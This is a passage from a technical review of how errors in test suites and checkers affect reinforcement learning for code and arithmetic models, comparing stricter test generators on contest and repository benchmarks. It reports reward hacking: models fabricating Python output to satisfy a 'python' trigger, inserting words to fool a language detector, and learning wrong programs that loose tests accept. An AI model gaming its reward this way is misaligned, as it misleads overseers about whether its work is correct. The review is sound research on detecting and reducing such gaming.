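Without errors the difference is 1, so random errors shrink the signal by the factor 1 − *a* − *b*. Statisticians call this factor the Youden index, which equals the acceptance rate plus the detection rate, minus 1.

The index can distinguish between suites that have nearly the same precision. A suite that accepts 90 percent of correct programs and rejects 90 percent of wrong ones has an index of 0.80. The suites by Qwen2.5-7B described earlier accept 18.6 percent of correct programs and reject 98.0 percent of wrong ones. Their precision is nearly the same as the first suite's on any mix of programs, but their index is only 0.17.

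Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the signal again. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that in large groups the average advantage of a correct program exceeds that of a wrong one by *J*/*σ*, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. From this they derive how *p*, the share of wrong programs the policy writes, changes during training. In the simplest case, with learning rate *η*,

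$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

The sign of *J* determines the direction of change, because the other factors on the right are positive and the minus sign is fixed. If *J* is positive, wrong programs gradually disappear. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is negative, wrong programs take over. Errors that leave *J* positive slow training but don't change where it ends up, hence the title. The theory requires that the policy sometimes write a correct program, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

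Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program's tests and then randomly changed some of the verdicts. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of 594 other problems.

| False acceptance rate *a* | False rejection rate *b* | *J* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
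| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The results change direction at about *J* = 0, as predicted. The runs stopped after 1,410 steps, so they can't show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

At *J* = 0.3, false acceptances did more damage than false rejections. The standard deviation can explain this. If 12.8 percent of programs are correct and each group contains eight programs, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong programs is about 0.75 with the false rejections and 0.60 with the false acceptances. Late in training, when most programs are correct, the same calculation gives a larger gap for the suite with false acceptances.

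Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, measured how much noise training tolerates in practice. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, with the share of tests passed as the reward. Each time a task came up, they reversed every test result for the whole group with probability *p*.

Reversing the rewards of a whole group flips the sign of its advantages. In the example with suite C, P and Q would get −1.73 and the wrong programs +0.58. If the noise rate is *p*, the average signal over many groups is 1 − 2*p* times its normal strength, so it still points in the right direction when *p* is below 50 percent.

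Late in training, the average score was within 1 percentage point of the noise-free score of 89.0 percent at every tested noise rate up to 20 percent, and 2.0 points below it at 30 percent. The best score of each run fell by an average of 8 points at 40 percent noise and 30 points at 50 percent. The uncertainty is considerable, since the 95 percent interval at 20 percent noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

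Reversing the results of individual programs lowered the best score more than reversing whole groups did. At a rate of 10 percent, the score fell from 90.0 to 86.4 percent, compared with 89.1 percent for whole groups, although the 86.4 figure comes from only two runs. Reversing a whole group still keeps its correct programs separate from its wrong ones, while reversing a single verdict groups a correct program with the wrong ones, or a wrong program with the correct ones.

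Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0 percent on a mathematics benchmark when the rewards for 40 percent of questions were flipped, compared with 75.9 percent without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30 percent were flipped, although the theory predicts only slower learning at that level.

### Why a suite's errors persist

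A test suite's errors are systematic. A suite that doesn't test 2000 accepts W2 every time the policy writes it. Zhang points out that such errors don't average out as random ones do, although Zhang's small models lost little on held-out tasks after training with MBPP's weak tests.

In the group of eight, the suite without the test for 2000 accepts two of the six wrong programs. Its false acceptance rate is one third and its Youden index is 0.67. If the suite made those errors at random, W2 and W4 would each receive an average reward of one third, well below the 1 that a correct program receives. Instead, the suite always gives W2 a reward of 1 and W4 a reward of 0.

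The index also changes as the policy learns. Once the policy stops writing W4, its only remaining mistake is W2, which always passes. The false acceptance rate is then 100 percent and the index is 0, although the suite has not changed. Every program in every group passes, so learning stops while the policy still writes W2.

False rejections also persist, but the policy can sometimes learn to avoid them. Suite D always rejects P and always accepts Q, so the policy can learn to write Q. If the tests require something the task doesn't specify, such as the function name in the Pylint case, the policy may never write a program that passes, and then it learns nothing from that task.

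### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on the question and the answer. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756 instead of programs, because a computer can check every answer exactly. They then added errors to the checker on purpose and trained two models for 500 steps. The table shows how often the trained models were right on 500 new sums:

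| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10 percent of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
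| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models were right 20.6 and 16.2 percent of the time.

Random errors and systematic false rejections mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected answers containing the formatting mark, the models stopped using it and then learned normally. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

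The models stopped improving because the checker accepted near misses. By about step 50, it was accepting almost every wrong answer they gave, so almost every answer earned the reward and training did little to make the models more exact. This plateau in arithmetic corresponds to a policy that has stopped writing W4 but still writes W2.

"Certainly" and "python" had very different effects because the models learned more than the words themselves. With "Certainly", they put the word in front of reasoning that was mostly correct. With "python", they began writing Python code and making up its output. In one example, the made-up answer was −33.05 instead of 79.637. Correct reasoning earned no more reward than made-up output, so the models lost the ability to do the sums.

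Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with the conditional advantage. They compute advantages *A*\* with an error-free checker and average them over *S*, the set of answers that contain the trigger:

$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A^*_i$$

A positive value means answers containing the trigger phrase are better than average. Fifty-one versions of OLMo were trained, each with a different three-word phrase that the checker always accepted. Frequent phrases usually led to a plateau if their value was positive and to collapse if it was negative. Rare phrases with a negative value tended to fade away. Rewarding "reason step by" made the model repeat its instructions instead of answering, and its accuracy fell to 2 percent. Rewarding "let me verify" did almost no harm, because the model learned to give correct answers without the phrase.

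The number of errors in a reward suite predicted the damage poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer rewards fewer wrong answers than accepting them on both sides, but it harmed the trained models more, especially OLMo.

Occasionally using an accurate checker helped. With one used every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was mostly only delayed, but preventing collapse required using it every second step. For code, an accurate checker would mean a far better test suite for at least some of the training.

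### When many tasks accept the same mistake

A policy uses the same parameters for every task, so a reward on one task can change the programs it writes for another. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this effect in *Wrong the Same Way*, using a model small enough that they could calculate the probability of every possible answer.

Their starting point is an argument that training shouldn't make a suite's errors worse. Many training setups subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength *β*. If *π*₀(*y*) is the starting model's probability of writing program *y*, the best possible policy under this penalty satisfies

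$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Every passing program has *r* = 1, so the formula multiplies all their probabilities by the same factor. Suppose the starting model writes correct programs 20 percent of the time, W2 10 percent of the time and failing programs 70 percent of the time. If W2 passes and the factor is 20 before normalization, the shares become about 60, 30 and 10 percent. Correct programs and W2 both become three times as common. In this idealized case, training only filters what the starting model already writes, so the hack fraction, the chance that a passing program is wrong, stays at one third.

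Real training moves shared parameters in small steps, often with a weak penalty or none. Li and colleagues trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters to multiply two digits from 2 to 9. There were 64 questions, each with 100 possible two-digit answers. For every question, the checker accepted the right answer and one wrong one, so the false acceptance rate was always 1 in 99. They varied only how many questions shared the same wrong answer.

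The hack fraction started at about 0.128. Training reduced it to 0.025 when each question had its own wrong answer, but raised it to 0.160 when all 64 questions shared one wrong answer. With the shared wrong answer, the model's accuracy was 84.0 percent instead of 97.4 percent.

The hack fraction depends on how many questions accept the same wrong answer because the questions that reject it train the model not to give it. If only one question accepts the answer, the other 63 penalize it whenever the model gives it, and because the questions share the model's parameters, the model becomes less likely to give it on any question. There is no such penalty if every question accepts the answer. When Li and colleagues used a separate copy of the model for each question, this dependence disappeared.

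It is less certain whether training raises the hack fraction above its starting value. The ten runs averaged 0.160, but they ranged from 0.02 to 0.56, and their median of 0.11 was slightly below the starting value. With a learning rate three times as high, the hack fraction rose in all ten runs, by an average of 0.60. With GRPO and groups of eight, it rose by 0.66.

Whether training reinforces a wrong answer also depends on the starting model. Li and colleagues calculate that other questions tend to reinforce a wrong answer if the questions that accept it account for enough of the model's tendency to give it. Their share has to exceed the model's current pass rate, so training may reinforce a mistake early on and suppress it later as the pass rate rises. Other effects of about the same size also influence the result, so the rule indicates only the direction of the change, not its size.

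A similar effect in code might involve a habit, such as never handling an empty list. If most suites omit that input, programs with the habit would pass on many tasks, but if only one suite omits it, training on the others would discourage the habit. This extrapolates from Li and colleagues' experiment, in which they planted the wrong answers themselves and "the same mistake" meant the same two digits. They suggest that the errors in Zhang's tests were specific to each task, which might help explain why training didn't make them more common.

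### Equal scores and unequal damage

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of repairing a checker that accepted two wrong answers to each of 64 questions. One wrong answer was the same for all the questions, and the other was different for each. One repair made the checker reject the shared answer, and the other made it reject the 64 specific answers. Each repair therefore eliminated 64 false acceptances and left 64.

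At the default learning rate, the model reached 98.7 percent accuracy after the first repair and 90.9 percent after the second. Most of this 8-point gap also appeared in a control model that shared no parameters between questions, so parameter sharing can't explain that part. At three times the learning rate, the gap was 38 points (95 percent interval 22 to 55), and only about 6 of those points appeared in the control model.

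A score that only counts accepted wrong answers could not have distinguished these repairs. The same limitation applies to a detection rate or mutation score on a fixed pool of programs, and to a Youden index calculated from such a pool. Coverage is even less related to which wrong programs pass. A score can still show that a suite is too poor to use. If the Youden index on the policy's own programs is zero or negative, more training is unlikely to help. But two suites with equal positive scores can produce very different policies.

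To choose between such suites, a developer needs to check which wrong programs pass, how often the policy writes them, and whether the same mistake passes on other tasks. Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. They recommend measuring false acceptances and false rejections separately on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training, and tracking a trusted measure of correctness alongside the reward. In the repair experiment, the reward was above 97 percent after either repair, so the reward alone would not have revealed the 38-point gap.

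## What stricter tests did for models trained on short programs

Researchers planted most of the errors in the experiments above. A more direct way to measure the value of better tests is to train two copies of a model on the same problems with different reward suites, then compare them on new problems. Several teams have done roughly this with programming-contest problems, and they usually report gains of one to three percentage points. The most carefully designed comparison, which used easier problems and smaller models, found almost no difference.

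The contest experiments measure their results mainly on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of a model's answers that are correct. Pass@10 is the chance that at least one of ten answers is correct.

### HardTestGen

Contest sites seldom publish their tests, so datasets of contest problems need new ones. Programs that give the right answers too slowly are especially hard to catch. He et al. give the example of summing the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks each path separately, which is fast on random trees because they are shallow. It runs out of time only on a large tree that forms one long chain, which a random generator will almost never produce. In their data, 30 percent of the wrong programs written by language models failed because of the time limit, compared with 14.9 percent of those written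 by people.

Their method, HardTestGen, has GPT-4o produce inputs in several ways:

- It writes ten small inputs directly.
- It writes a program that generates random legal inputs. If a problem has only a few possible answers, such as yes and no, it writes one generator for each answer.
- It describes flawed programs, thinks of situations in which they would fail or run too long, and writes a generator for each situation.

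GPT-4o also writes a validator that removes illegal inputs. For about a quarter of the problems, it writes a function that compares outputs when several answers are correct. The method then runs up to eight human solutions on the remaining inputs and accepts their outputs as expected values if two solutions agree on more than 90 percent of the inputs.

He and colleagues compared these suites with those of TACO, an older dataset for which a language model wrote the inputs directly:

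| Programs written by | Precision, TACO | Precision, HardTestGen | Acceptance rate, TACO | Acceptance rate, HardTestGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 61.0% | 79.2% | 79.0% | 91.7% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 93.2% | 75.4% | 96.5% |
| People | 81.5% | 79.1% | 80.8% | 93.0% |

Both suites ran on the same programs, so the figures show how many wrong programs one accepted relative to the other, although precision does not measure the share of wrong programs a suite detects. On the hardest problems, HardTestGen's suites accepted about 18 percent as many of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's wrong programs as TACO's did. On the easiest problems, they accepted about 70 percent more than TACO's. TACO's suites accepted fewer wrong programs there partly because they rejected many programs overall, including a fifth of the correct ones.

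For the training experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on about 5,000 problems in both datasets, once with each set of tests. They chose the best version from the first 100 steps of each run and tested it on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Trained with TACO's tests | 37.0% | 57.1% |
| Trained with HardTestGen's tests | 39.4% | 64.8% |

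The comparison is well controlled, since only the tests differ, but it is small. The gap in pass@10 is 8 problems out of 105, and each set of tests has only one result. Even the better tests raised pass@1 by less than a point.

The team also tried self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate its own answers. For each of 4,989 problems, they collected one answer that passed HardTestGen's tests, one that failed, and one chosen at random. Training on any of these sets lowered pass@1, to 36.0 percent with the passing answers, 34.0 percent with the failing ones and 32.8 percent with the random ones. Random answers should not be worse than failing ones, so a difference of about a point probably means little here. Pass@10 followed the expected order, at 60.0 percent for passing answers, 57.1 for random and 54.9 for failing. The team used the same tests throughout, so the experiment shows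 that sorting answers by test results helps, but not that stricter tests sort them better.

### CodeContests+ and suites that reject everything

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the tests in DeepMind's CodeContests dataset. For each problem, one language-model agent writes a generator program and about 20 commands that make it produce small, large and tricky inputs. A second agent writes a validator, and the first uses the validator's error messages to fix the generator. A third agent writes a checker.

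The old and new suites were run on 1.72 million human submissions to 10,166 problems. On more than 4,000 of these problems, the old suite rejected at least 90 percent of the wrong programs but accepted at most 10 percent of the correct ones. These suites would look excellent if judged only by how many wrong programs they reject. They rejected correct programs mainly because of illegal inputs and missing checkers. The new tests nearly doubled the number of problems whose suites had high rates of both rejecting wrong programs and accepting correct ones. A version with a quarter as many tests as the old dataset still raised that number by over 80 percent.

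Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-32B, on examples of reasoning and trained it with each set of tests. On LiveCodeBench, the new tests raised the score from 95.8 to 96.5 percent on easy problems, from 78.6 to 81.2 percent on medium ones and from 32.9 to 34.0 percent on hard ones. There was again one result for each set of tests.

Detection and acceptance changed together, so the experiment can't show which produced the gain. A higher acceptance rate could have had a large effect, because the model learns nothing from a problem whose suite rejects every program. The old tests may have left it with far fewer usable problems.

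The choice of problems also favored the new tests. The team trained on problems for which the new suites had scored at least 90 percent on both rates, but the old suites didn't have to meet any such standard. The gain would probably have been smaller with randomly chosen problems.

### RobustTests

In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of generating tests for the same problems. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems from CodeContests+ that the model had solved in some attempts but not all. Each suite had about 40 tests.

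The paper's own method, RobustTests, starts with faulty programs that pass some existing tests and fail others. It gives these programs to a language model, which writes tests meant to make them fail. A validator removes illegal inputs, and a reference solution supplies the expected outputs. The method keeps only the tests that catch at least one faulty program, groups them by which faulty programs they catch, and picks some from every group.

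| Source of the tests | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|
| HardTestGen, reimplemented by the team | 65.25% |
| CodeContests+ | 65.41% |
| Written directly by a language model | 65.75% |
| CodeContests-O, which revises tests after running correct and wrong programs | 66.21% |
| RobustTests | 67.84% |

All these runs used a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. The team's headline figure for RobustTests, 68.39 percent, comes from a run with a different reward as well. That reward was 1.1 for passing every test, −0.1 for passing none, and one tenth of the fraction of tests passed in all other cases.

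HardTestGen and CodeContests+ did no better here than tests that a language model wrote directly. Their developers reported gains over a different baseline, the old TACO and CodeContests suites. The directly written tests were checked against a reference solution, so they should have fewer wrong answers than those suites. More elaborate tests may help a lot when they replace badly broken ones but little when the existing tests are passable.

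The team also removed parts of RobustTests to see what each contributed. Choosing 40 varied tests from those already in CodeContests+ raised the score from 65.41 to 66.91 percent, more than half of the full gain of 2.4 points. Adding the new tests without the varied selection raised it about as much, to 66.82 percent.

Leaving out the validator lowered the score from 67.84 to 66.02 percent. The validator had rejected around 30 percent of the generated tests, so of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of incorrect tests. With partial credit for passing some of the tests, the drop was 1.2 points instead of 1.8.

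When Zhang and colleagues inspected by hand the tests that the validator had accepted, they found that about 10 percent were still invalid. If these were spread evenly, nearly every suite of 40 tests would contain at least one. The model still learned, so probably either the invalid tests were concentrated in certain problems or many correct programs happened to give the same outputs as the reference solution on the invalid inputs.

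### Comparisons in which the problems may also differ

*Klear-CodeTest* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) generates both ordinary and extreme inputs and keeps those on which two known solutions agree. It reports an acceptance rate of 91.4 percent and a detection rate of 87.8 percent, compared with 89.1 and 84.3 percent for the generated tests in CodeContests. These rates are hard to interpret because the team counted a program as correct only if it passed every suite's tests, so every suite should accept 100 percent of the correct programs.

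Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with 16 tests per problem. After 65 steps, the model's score on LiveCodeBench had risen from 54.1 percent to 57.3 percent with training on TACO's tests, and to 59.1 percent with training on the new ones. But they selected 3,000 problems separately for each run, after excluding those that the model never solved according to that run's tests. The two runs may therefore have used different problems, and any problem whose tests rejected every correct program would have been excluded.

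In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues also replaced TACO's tests, after finding that about 40 percent of its problems had five or fewer tests. They had language models of different sizes write wrong solutions, as stand-ins for programmers of different skill, and kept about 20 tests per problem that caught them. The detection rate rose from 89.3 to 94.7 percent. This result may be too favorable, because they measured it on wrong programs produced in the same way as those used to select the tests. They report no acceptance rate.

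They then trained four models with 7 billion parameters. The scores here are averages over LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, a version of MBPP with many more tests:

| Model | Before training | TACO's tests | Themis's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 52.7% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 52.9% | 55.3% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42.6% | 54.9% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 57.2% | 57.9% | 59.4% |

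The paper reports 56.7 percent for the first model with Themis's tests, but its columns average to 53.9. The new tests helped all four models, by 0.8 to 1.8 points, and that consistency is more convincing than any single pair of runs. However, the method failed to produce tests for some problems and the team dropped those problems, so the tests may not be the only difference here either.

Ye and colleagues also experimented with KodCode, a dataset whose problems and tests both come from language models. Training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 random KodCode problems lowered its average score from 57.2 to 56.7 percent. Almost every answer soon earned the full reward, which left the model little to learn from. The team blames weak tests, although easy problems would have the same effect. Removing easy problems and those with few tests raised the average to 57.7 percent, and replacing the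 tests for the remaining problems raised it to 58.8 percent.

### The preregistered MBPP experiment

The most thorough comparison is the MBPP experiment by Zhang, who is not the researcher behind RobustTests. Zhang preregistered it, fixing the main analyses in writing before seeing the results. Rajan had called for an experiment of this kind.

Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 MBPP tasks, using either MBPP's own tests, about three per task, or only the extra tests from MBPP+, about 105 per task. Each version had five runs of 400 steps with different random seeds. The trained models then attempted 128 other MBPP tasks and the 164 HumanEval+ problems, and were always scored on the larger sets of extra tests.

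The models trained with the stricter tests did better by 0.20 percentage points, with a 90 percent interval from −0.42 to 0.74. The upper bound on their advantage was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point limit Zhang had set in advance for a negligible difference. The pooled difference also stayed within that limit for two other small models, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

But both versions improved on the starting model by only about two points, so a loss of 0.75 points could still be more than a third of the gain from training.

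The weak tests made the training reward misleading. They rewarded about 59 percent of the programs, while the strict tests rewarded about 50 percent. The false reward was concentrated on the tasks that Zhang's check of sampled answers had flagged before training. On the 77 flagged tasks, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173. The rank correlation between the advance check and the false reward was 0.80 for the first model and 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two. Repairing the 18 worst suites would have removed about half of the false reward.

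Only 48 percent of the falsely rewarded programs, meaning those that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones, were truly wrong. Zhang's first audit put the share at 69 percent, but Zhang then found more faults in the extra tests. Some tests rejected correct code, for example, and others used inputs that the task didn't allow. The interval for the 48 percent figure is wide, from 36 to 61 percent, because the errors cluster in a few tasks. The shares for the other two models were 45 and 63 percent, although Zhang audited the Llama programs less thoroughly. Overall, about 15 percent of the programs rewarded by the weak tests failed the extra ones, so only about 7 percent of the rewarded programs were verifiably wrong.

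That 15 percent did not grow during training. It was 14.5 percent in the first quarter of the steps and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference within the noise. Zhang repeated the experiment for 800 steps with the DeepSeek and Llama models, using three seeds each, and again found no growth. The result is solid for DeepSeek but less certain for Llama, where the analysis had a 63 percent chance of missing a rise of about four points.

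Training with weak tests seems to have selected mistakes that the untrained models already made instead of teaching new ones, as in the idealized case described earlier. Zhang compared the untrained and trained models on 11 tasks where false reward persisted. On 9 of these, the characteristic wrong output was at least as common among the untrained models' false passes as among the trained models'.

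A small average difference could hide larger losses on particular tasks. On the 47 held-out MBPP tasks whose original tests were weak, the strictly trained models were ahead by 1.60 points, compared with 0.03 points on the other 81. But Zhang chose this split after seeing the data, and five tasks accounted for 60 percent of the gap. For the DeepSeek model, the difference was in the opposite direction.

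### Why the MBPP result differs

Model size may explain the difference in results, but none of these experiments involved training models of clearly different sizes with the same two sets of tests. Zhang's models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the others had 4 to 32 billion. The gains in the contest experiments don't clearly increase with size, and at 32 billion parameters, four of the five sources of tests in the RobustTests comparison gave nearly the same score. Size may still matter below 4 billion parameters.

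Zhang trained for more steps than He and colleagues or Fu and colleagues, but each step used very few programs. Zhang's counts imply about 16 programs per step and 6,400 per run, so each task came up only about three times. Ye and colleagues used 256 programs per step for about 1,000 steps, or 40 times as many programs in total. Zhang's models therefore had little opportunity to learn from either set of tests, and doubling the number of steps did little to change that.

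The difficulty of the problems seems to matter too. Three of the contest experiments report how much the better tests added on LiveCodeBench at each level:

| Tests | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | +0.7 | +2.6 | +1.1 |
| Klear-CodeTest | +0.1 | +2.6 | +1.5 |
| Themis (average of four models) | −0.2 | +2.3 | +0.6 |

The gains are largest on medium problems in all three experiments. In the first two, the models already solved over 95 percent of the easy problems, so they could hardly improve. The Themis models solved fewer than 60 percent of the easy problems and still gained nothing on them on average. MBPP tasks are short and easy, which fits Zhang's result. Yet the Themis models gained 1.1 to 2.4 points on MBPP+ after training on contest problems. Better tests can therefore improve results on easy tasks, at least when the training problems are harder.

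MBPP's original tests also had fewer errors to correct. When Qwen2.5-Coder-7B attempted the hardest contest problems, over 80 percent of the programs that passed TACO's tests were wrong. For Zhang's models, the figure was between 7 and 15 percent, depending on whether one trusts the audit or the extra tests. The theory of random errors predicts that so few false acceptances would slow learning only slightly.

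The contest experiments also replaced suites that often rejected correct programs. TACO's suites rejected about a fifth or more of them, and thousands of the CodeContests suites rejected nearly all of them. MBPP's original tests rarely did so, since only 1.25 percent of the programs that earned reward from the extra tests failed the original ones. Zhang's stricter tests therefore had almost no false rejections to remove, and they added some.

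This difference could explain much of the disagreement. It would also explain why HardTestGen and CodeContests+ lost their advantage when RobustTests compared them with tests already checked against a reference solution. The evidence is indirect, because none of these experiments compared training on two sets of suites that reject the same wrong programs but accept different shares of the correct ones.

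## What stricter and more correct tests did for models trained on repository tasks

Repository tasks often leave the required output partly open, whereas contest problems specify it exactly. The policy works as an agent that reads an issue, explores the project's files, runs commands and edits the code. Hidden tests then determine the reward, which is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The tests usually come from the change the project's developers made to fix the issue. Some fail on the original code and must pass after the policy's edits, while others already pass and must keep passing.

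Such tests can demand details that the issue doesn't mention, as in the Pylint case, or overlook mistakes that the developer didn't make. Collections of these tasks usually apply only the fail-to-pass criterion. In late 2026, two teams looked for both kinds of error in these collections and then trained models to see how much the errors mattered.

### Stricter tests in Arctic-SWE

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) began with 21,099 tasks from three collections and confirmed that the tests worked as intended on the buggy code and the reference patch for 17,861 of them. For each of these 17,861 tasks, a language model (Qwen3.8-27B) wrote plausible patches that didn't fix the issue and correct patches that differed from the reference. The program that computes the reward in training also scored these patches.

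In 5,351 tasks (30 percent), a plausible but wrong patch earned the full reward. In one task, the issue is that Pillow, a Python image library, raises an error when inverting a black-and-white image. Much like suite A, the only test of the fix calls the function and ignores the result, so a patch that returns the image unchanged passes. Another 3,143 tasks (17.6 percent) had tests that rejected correct patches. As in Rajan's audit, these are shares of tasks, so they don't show how often a policy would write such patches. They also depend on a model's judgment of which patches were wrong.

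The same model then tried to strengthen the 5,351 loose suites. Each new check had to follow from the issue or the project's public behavior, and the finished suite had to fail on the buggy code and pass with the reference patch. This worked for 4,909 tasks, 4,889 of which were usable in training. Some repairs were tiny. For example, one old test contained `assertTrue(len(acls), 1)`, which passes for any non-empty list because the second argument is the message to print on failure, though it looks like a check for exactly one entry. The new version compares the whole list with the expected one.

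Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the 4,889 tasks twice, once with each version of the tests, and evaluated both resulting models on 483 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The model trained with the stricter tests solved 59.1 percent at step 200. The other model scored lower at every step where the team measured both, and its best score through step 350 was 55.5 percent.

There was only one run with each version, as in most of the paper's comparisons. Scores also fluctuate within a run. In one of the team's other runs, the checkpoints between steps 220 and 380 scored from 56.5 to 62.0 percent, so a lead of 3.6 points at a single checkpoint could be luck. Leading at every checkpoint is better evidence, but checkpoints from the same run aren't independent.

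It is also unclear how many correct patches the new tests reject. The instructions ruled out tests of private functions or of wording specific to the reference patch, but the reference was the only correct program that each suite had to accept. Suite D would meet that requirement if Q were the reference. The team later added a check that the new suite rejects a specific wrong patch that the old one accepted, but it has run this check on only 20 tasks, and only after preparing the suites used in training.

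### False rejections in SWE-Gym

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, a different team from the one behind RobustTests, audited SWE-Gym, a collection of 2,438 tasks. They looked for false rejections in three steps:

1. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each read the issue, the tests for the new behavior and the relevant code. They flag any assertion that might reject a correct patch.
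2. Each model writes a *witness* for the flagged assertion and runs the tests on it. A witness is a patch that follows the issue but differs from the reference in the flagged detail.
3. If the tests reject a witness that its author considers reasonable, the task counts as flawed. When the models disagree or are unsure, they review each other's witnesses and debate.

Aggarwal and Hu's judges only described such alternative fixes. Running a fix against the tests can prove that they reject it, but a model still judges whether the fix reflects a fair reading of the issue.

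Of the 2,001 tasks whose assertions the models judged, 1,091 (55 percent) had a test that rejected a correct fix. About half of these cases involved behavior not requested in the issue. According to the issue for one task from moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services, removing a nonexistent permission should raise a certain error. The test also requires the exact message "No policy is associated with the given resource." The untrained model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved this task in none of eight attempts. After the team added one sentence with the message to the issue, the model succeeded in seven.

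The true share may be somewhat below 55 percent. Two of the researchers examined 45 flagged assertions without seeing the verdicts, and they agreed that 33 checked something that neither the issue nor the repository settled. Liu and colleagues found unstated requirements or overly restrictive tests in only about a quarter of their tasks. But they used different collections and judged each task as a whole instead of each assertion.

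Flawed tests were especially common in tasks that models never solved. Zhang and colleagues drew 512 of the original tasks for training, leaving out those that the untrained model always solved. Among the tasks that it never solved in eight attempts, 74 percent had a test that rejected correct fixes, compared with 20 percent of those it sometimes solved. Another team's human labels show a similar contrast, 61 percent against 21 percent. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) also reports that a model judging the issue and the tests together rated tasks with a zero success rate as low quality much more often than other tasks.

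### Why a pass-rate filter leaves the harmful errors

Many developers already drop the tasks that a model never solves, which may remove most of the flawed ones. Dropping these tasks mostly saves computing time, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail.

The 512 tasks included 57 flawed ones that the model never solved. These made up 11.1 percent of the groups in training but only 0.9 percent of the groups with mixed rewards, the ones that change the policy. Another 85 flawed tasks were sometimes solved, and they supplied 19.5 percent of the mixed groups. Dropping every task the model never solved would therefore remove 40 percent of the flawed tasks but only 4 percent of the mixed groups from flawed tasks.

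One of the sometimes-solved tasks is to add a warning when users of pandas, a data library, pass JSON text directly to a function. The issue doesn't specify the wording, but the test requires the developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning. Two reproduced the sentence and earned the reward, while four others failed only because of their wording. Those four received the same negative advantage as a patch that fixes nothing.

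Only some mixed groups from flawed tasks contain such a mistake. Zhang and colleagues could switch off all the flagged assertions in 20 of the sometimes-solved tasks and rerun the tests. About 30 percent of the patches that had received no reward then passed, and 26 of 49 mixed groups contained at least one of these patches.

### Training on audited tasks

The team added missing requirements to some issues and removed the other flawed tasks. The resulting dataset, SWE-Gym-Verified, has 1,087 tasks, including 184 with repaired issues. Models verified the tasks, and people checked only a sample.

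They then trained Qwen3.5-9B on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. The original and audited sets were about equally difficult for the untrained model. In the filtered set, sometimes-solved tasks replaced the 77 original tasks that the model never solved. A fourth set added stricter tests to the audited tasks. The results are averages over the three runs:

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified (397 tasks) | SWE-bench Pro, version 2 | Average gain over both |
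|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | +1.4 |
| Original, filtered by pass rate | 61.3% | 51.4% | +0.9 |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | +3.9 |
| Audited, with stricter tests | 62.6% | 57.3% | +4.5 |

Training on the audited tasks raised scores by 2.4 points more than training on the original ones on the first benchmark, and by 2.7 points more on the second. The gains from individual runs overlapped between the two groups on each benchmark, but averaged over both benchmarks, every audited run gained more than every original run. If the choice of tasks made no difference, that would happen by chance one time in 20.

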